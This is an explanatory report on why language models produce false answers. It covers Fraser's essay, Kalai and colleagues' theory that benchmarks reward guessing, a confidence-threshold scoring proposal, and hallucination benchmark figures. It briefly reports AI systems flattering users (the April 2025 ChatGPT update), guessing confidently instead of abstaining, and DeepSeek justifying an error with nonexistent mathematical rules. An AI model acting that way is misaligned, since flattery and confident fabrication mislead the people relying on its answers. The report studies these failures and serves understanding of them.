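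Riley told Fraser that the essay was "one of the most helpful explanations of AI that I've found". Fraser was glad to hear it, because it wasn't among his most noticed pieces. He said the one people talk about most describes ChatGPT as a fictional character. A comment below the interview supports this, since the reader had looked up Fraser's work and built a workshop around a different essay, "Who are we talking to when we talk to these bots?"

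Other published responses that name the essay are hard to find. Karpathy wrote his post before the essay came out, and the later arguments over "bullshit", "confabulation" and "guesses" are about LLMs in general rather than Fraser's essay. Fraser's examples have drawn more reaction. He says people often assume his screenshots are fake, and Riley recalls someone on Twitter trying to shame him for undermining trust in AI. Riley uses Fraser's test questions in his own workshops.

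## Whether false outputs can be engineered away

Fraser doubts that developers can correct a language model one mistake at a time. He told Riley that progress isn't "monotonic", meaning that a change that improves a model's answers to some prompts can make its answers to others worse. All the answers depend on the same internal numbers, so training that corrects one answer can also change others.

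Fraser's example is the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, which had looked like an improvement in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI removed the flattery by restoring the earlier version, which also undid any improvements the update had made. This one case shows that such side effects happen, but not how often.

### Riddles, line-ups and long sums

Later models' performance on Fraser's altered riddles gives a second kind of evidence. By 2025 they rarely failed the Monty Hall riddle with transparent doors, but they still had trouble with the one about a man and his son who are taken to a surgeon after a car accident. (In the well-known version, the surgeon is the boy's mother.) Fraser suspected that companies were "whack-a-moling" the most obvious examples. The uneven result fits his suspicion, since a general improvement at altered riddles should have helped with both. But the surgeon riddle could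 simply be harder, so new, unpublished riddles would be a better test.

As Fraser ran out of riddles, he turned to tasks where a model has to get many things right at once. Deep Research's report on basketball line-ups was right for about nine of the 30 teams. It also described one player as "on loan" to the New York Knicks, though NBA teams don't loan players. Fraser called the report useless, and it was, but the rate of individual mistakes may have been fairly low. If the system named each of a team's five starters correctly with probability 0.79, independently of the rest, it would get all five right 0.79⁵, or 31%, of the time, which is about nine teams in 30. The actual mistakes probably came in clusters, for instance when the system found the wrong game.

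The same arithmetic weakens his inference that a model which gets a 40-digit sum wrong "wasn't adding". A model that adds column by column and gets each column right 99% of the time will get 98% of two-digit sums right (0.99²), but only 67% of 40-digit sums (0.99⁴⁰). This fits Fraser's finding that the models he tried handled shorter sums well. There are nearly 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far more than any collection of text could hold, so a model that usually adds such numbers correctly can't be recalling the totals and must be computing them somehow, though not reliably.

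### A forecast that missed

In April 2024, around the time of Fraser's essay, Raza Habib, the head of the software company Humanloop, expressed a very different view at a Fortune conference in London. According to *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024), he was optimistic that developers could solve the problem, and said "Within a year" when pressed for a date.

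Habib reasoned that before companies train a model on human preferences, its confidence in an answer is a good guide to whether the answer is true, and that training undoes this. In his view, the knowledge is therefore "kind of there already", and developers only have to preserve it.

The year ended in April 2025. On 11 May, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. On *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, every model had a calibration error above 70%. Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a model with 90% stated confidence and 10% accuracy is off by 80 points.

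Habib's diagnosis was more accurate than his predicted date, because OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 show that calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. But even perfect calibration wouldn't remove errors. When a perfectly calibrated model gives answers with 60% confidence, four in ten of them will be wrong. Calibration reduces errors only if something then discards the low-confidence answers.

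### Facts that appear only once

The theorem by Kalai and colleagues links a base model's false output to its mistakes in telling valid statements from errors, and it helps explain which facts the model gets wrong. Generating a valid statement is harder than recognizing one, because the model has to pick it from among all the invalid statements it could have produced. If nothing in the training text distinguishes valid statements from invalid ones, the model must produce false output.

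Large models seldom misspell words because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have none. In their summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, which no algorithm, however advanced, could learn to do for a new pet.

They also estimate how many such errors to expect. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training collection are about people whose birthday appears only once. An old statistical method, which goes back to Alan Turing, uses the share of items that appear once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of further birthday questions, if they follow the same pattern, will be about someone whose birthday the model never saw. A base model that has learned how people write about birthdays will usually give a date anyway, and it will nearly always be wrong because there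 are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

The exact theorem subtracts corrections from the guaranteed minimum error rate for the number of possible wrong answers, the size of the collection and any miscalibration. With 100 million birthday statements, the first two corrections lower that minimum from 20% to about 18%. With only 1,000 statements, they would reduce it to zero.

This argument doesn't depend on Fraser's contrast between training and use, because the errors appear even when people ask only the kinds of questions that the training text answers truthfully. But the theory has its own idealizations. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a "fact" as anything the source of the training documents might contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement missing from Wikipedia,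 even a true one. The 2025 paper instead separates valid statements from errors directly.

Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable for finished products. A system built from a calculator and a list of questions with stored answers could respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it couldn't do most of what people want from a chatbot, so the practical question is how much usefulness a developer must give up to avoid each error.

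### Tests that reward guessing

Later stages of training should teach the base model to abstain, that is, to decline or admit that it doesn't know. This has only partly worked, and Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks used to test models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at best. A developer who wants high scores therefore has a reason to build a model that always guesses.

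They propose putting a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, its average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, which must be a slip.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining at 0 is better. Under ordinary grading the same guess would average +0.6.

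Stating the threshold in the test's instructions also matters, because a single model can then adapt to it and do well at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess it to choose the best amount of caution. Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks for subjects such as programming, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

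The incentive to guess is real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a company can train its models to abstain even when other people's benchmarks reward guessing. OpenAI has done so, with some success.

### What abstention, search, tools and checking change

Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
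|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The newer model's accuracy was two points lower, but it made almost two-thirds fewer errors. It would rank lower if only right answers counted. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, it would score −4 out of 100, compared with −51 for the older model. But it was still wrong on 26 of the 48 questions it answered out of every hundred. Abstention removes false statements without adding knowledge, and here it didn't remove enough of them to make the remaining answers trustworthy.

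Search can supply facts that the network lacks. If the software fetches a newspaper report on the 2023 Nobel Prize and puts it in the prompt, the network no longer depends on its training for Jon Fosse's name, and "Jon" becomes a very likely next token. This should help most with facts that appear once or never in the training text. However, errors can then come from choosing the wrong pages or misreading them, as illustrated by the basketball report that Deep Research produced while searching the web. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their research survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also warn that checking facts by retrieval depends heavily on the quality of the retrieved material. They conclude that no single method completely removes hallucination and that combining methods is the most promising approach.

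A calculator would handle Fraser's long sums. He notes that Wolfram Alpha, an online calculating service, solves an equation without producing text along the way. A model with such a tool only has to copy the numbers in and the result out. It can still miscopy a digit or fail to use the tool, but it no longer has to carry digits across 40 columns.

Developers can also train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward it for being right instead of for pleasing a rater. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, get much of their ability from this kind of training. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. V3 probably had trouble partly because the network receives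 the word in chunks called tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters.

Fraser was less impressed when he read DeepSeek's reasoning in 2025. It often reached the right answer quickly, then cast doubt on it and repeated the same steps. He found that models got simple problems with numbers ending in .9 and .11 wrong about half the time, and he once saw DeepSeek justify its mistake with mathematical rules that don't exist.

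Progress since then has been enormous where a program can check the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also cites AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. A computer checked every step of that work. Such a checker makes false guesses nearly harmless, because it rejects them before anyone relies on them. Habib had hoped for something similar in 2024, when he said that models should act as "conjecture machines" whose strange proposals something else would filter.

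No such checker exists for most statements about people and events. If training awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, it rewards guessing, as the benchmarks do.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this tendency directly with hard factual questions about subjects such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are false.

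Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, which leaves 420 out of every 1,000. It gave wrong answers to 11% of those, or about 46, which is 4.6% of all the questions. The last column below converts the other rates the same way. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 follows from its published net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The announcement gives no accuracy for GPT-6.2 Astra but ranks it second to Claude Fable 5.2, so the table assumes 68%, the score of the earlier leader, Claude Fable 5.1.

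| Model | Right, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68% (assumed) | 59% | about 19% |

GPT-6.2 Astra probably contains the most knowledge of these four, and it also gives the most false answers. A low rate alone doesn't show that a model contains much knowledge. In September, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, 1%, and a program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0%.

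The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives that model a rate of 15% on the previous version of the benchmark, against 4% on the current one. On the older version, Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%, but Argon guessed less, so their overall scores were nearly equal, at 42 and 43. Those scores deduct one point per wrong answer. With a three-point deduction, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6. A user might prefer Astra if they can easily check its answers, but would otherwise be better off with Argon.

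These figures are much better than those of a year earlier. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, it found that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). From GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a model can become more cautious without becoming less accurate. OpenAI's own hallucination figure, which comes from a different test, also fell, from 12.2% to 4.2%, according to the first version of the announcement that Forlini examined.

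Scoreboards have begun to change slightly in the way Kalai and colleagues wanted. The overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives 5% of its weight to avoiding false answers on this benchmark and 10% to accuracy on it.

### Right once, and right every time

Fraser's critics answer his screenshots with screenshots of correct replies. Kelly and colleagues measured how much a single correct reply can overstate a model's reliability. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

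Much of that drop may come from repetition alone, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the results don't give an error rate for everyday use. Still, these models are from the generation that does research mathematics, so their failures fit Fraser's point about uneven improvement well. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with pictures than with text.
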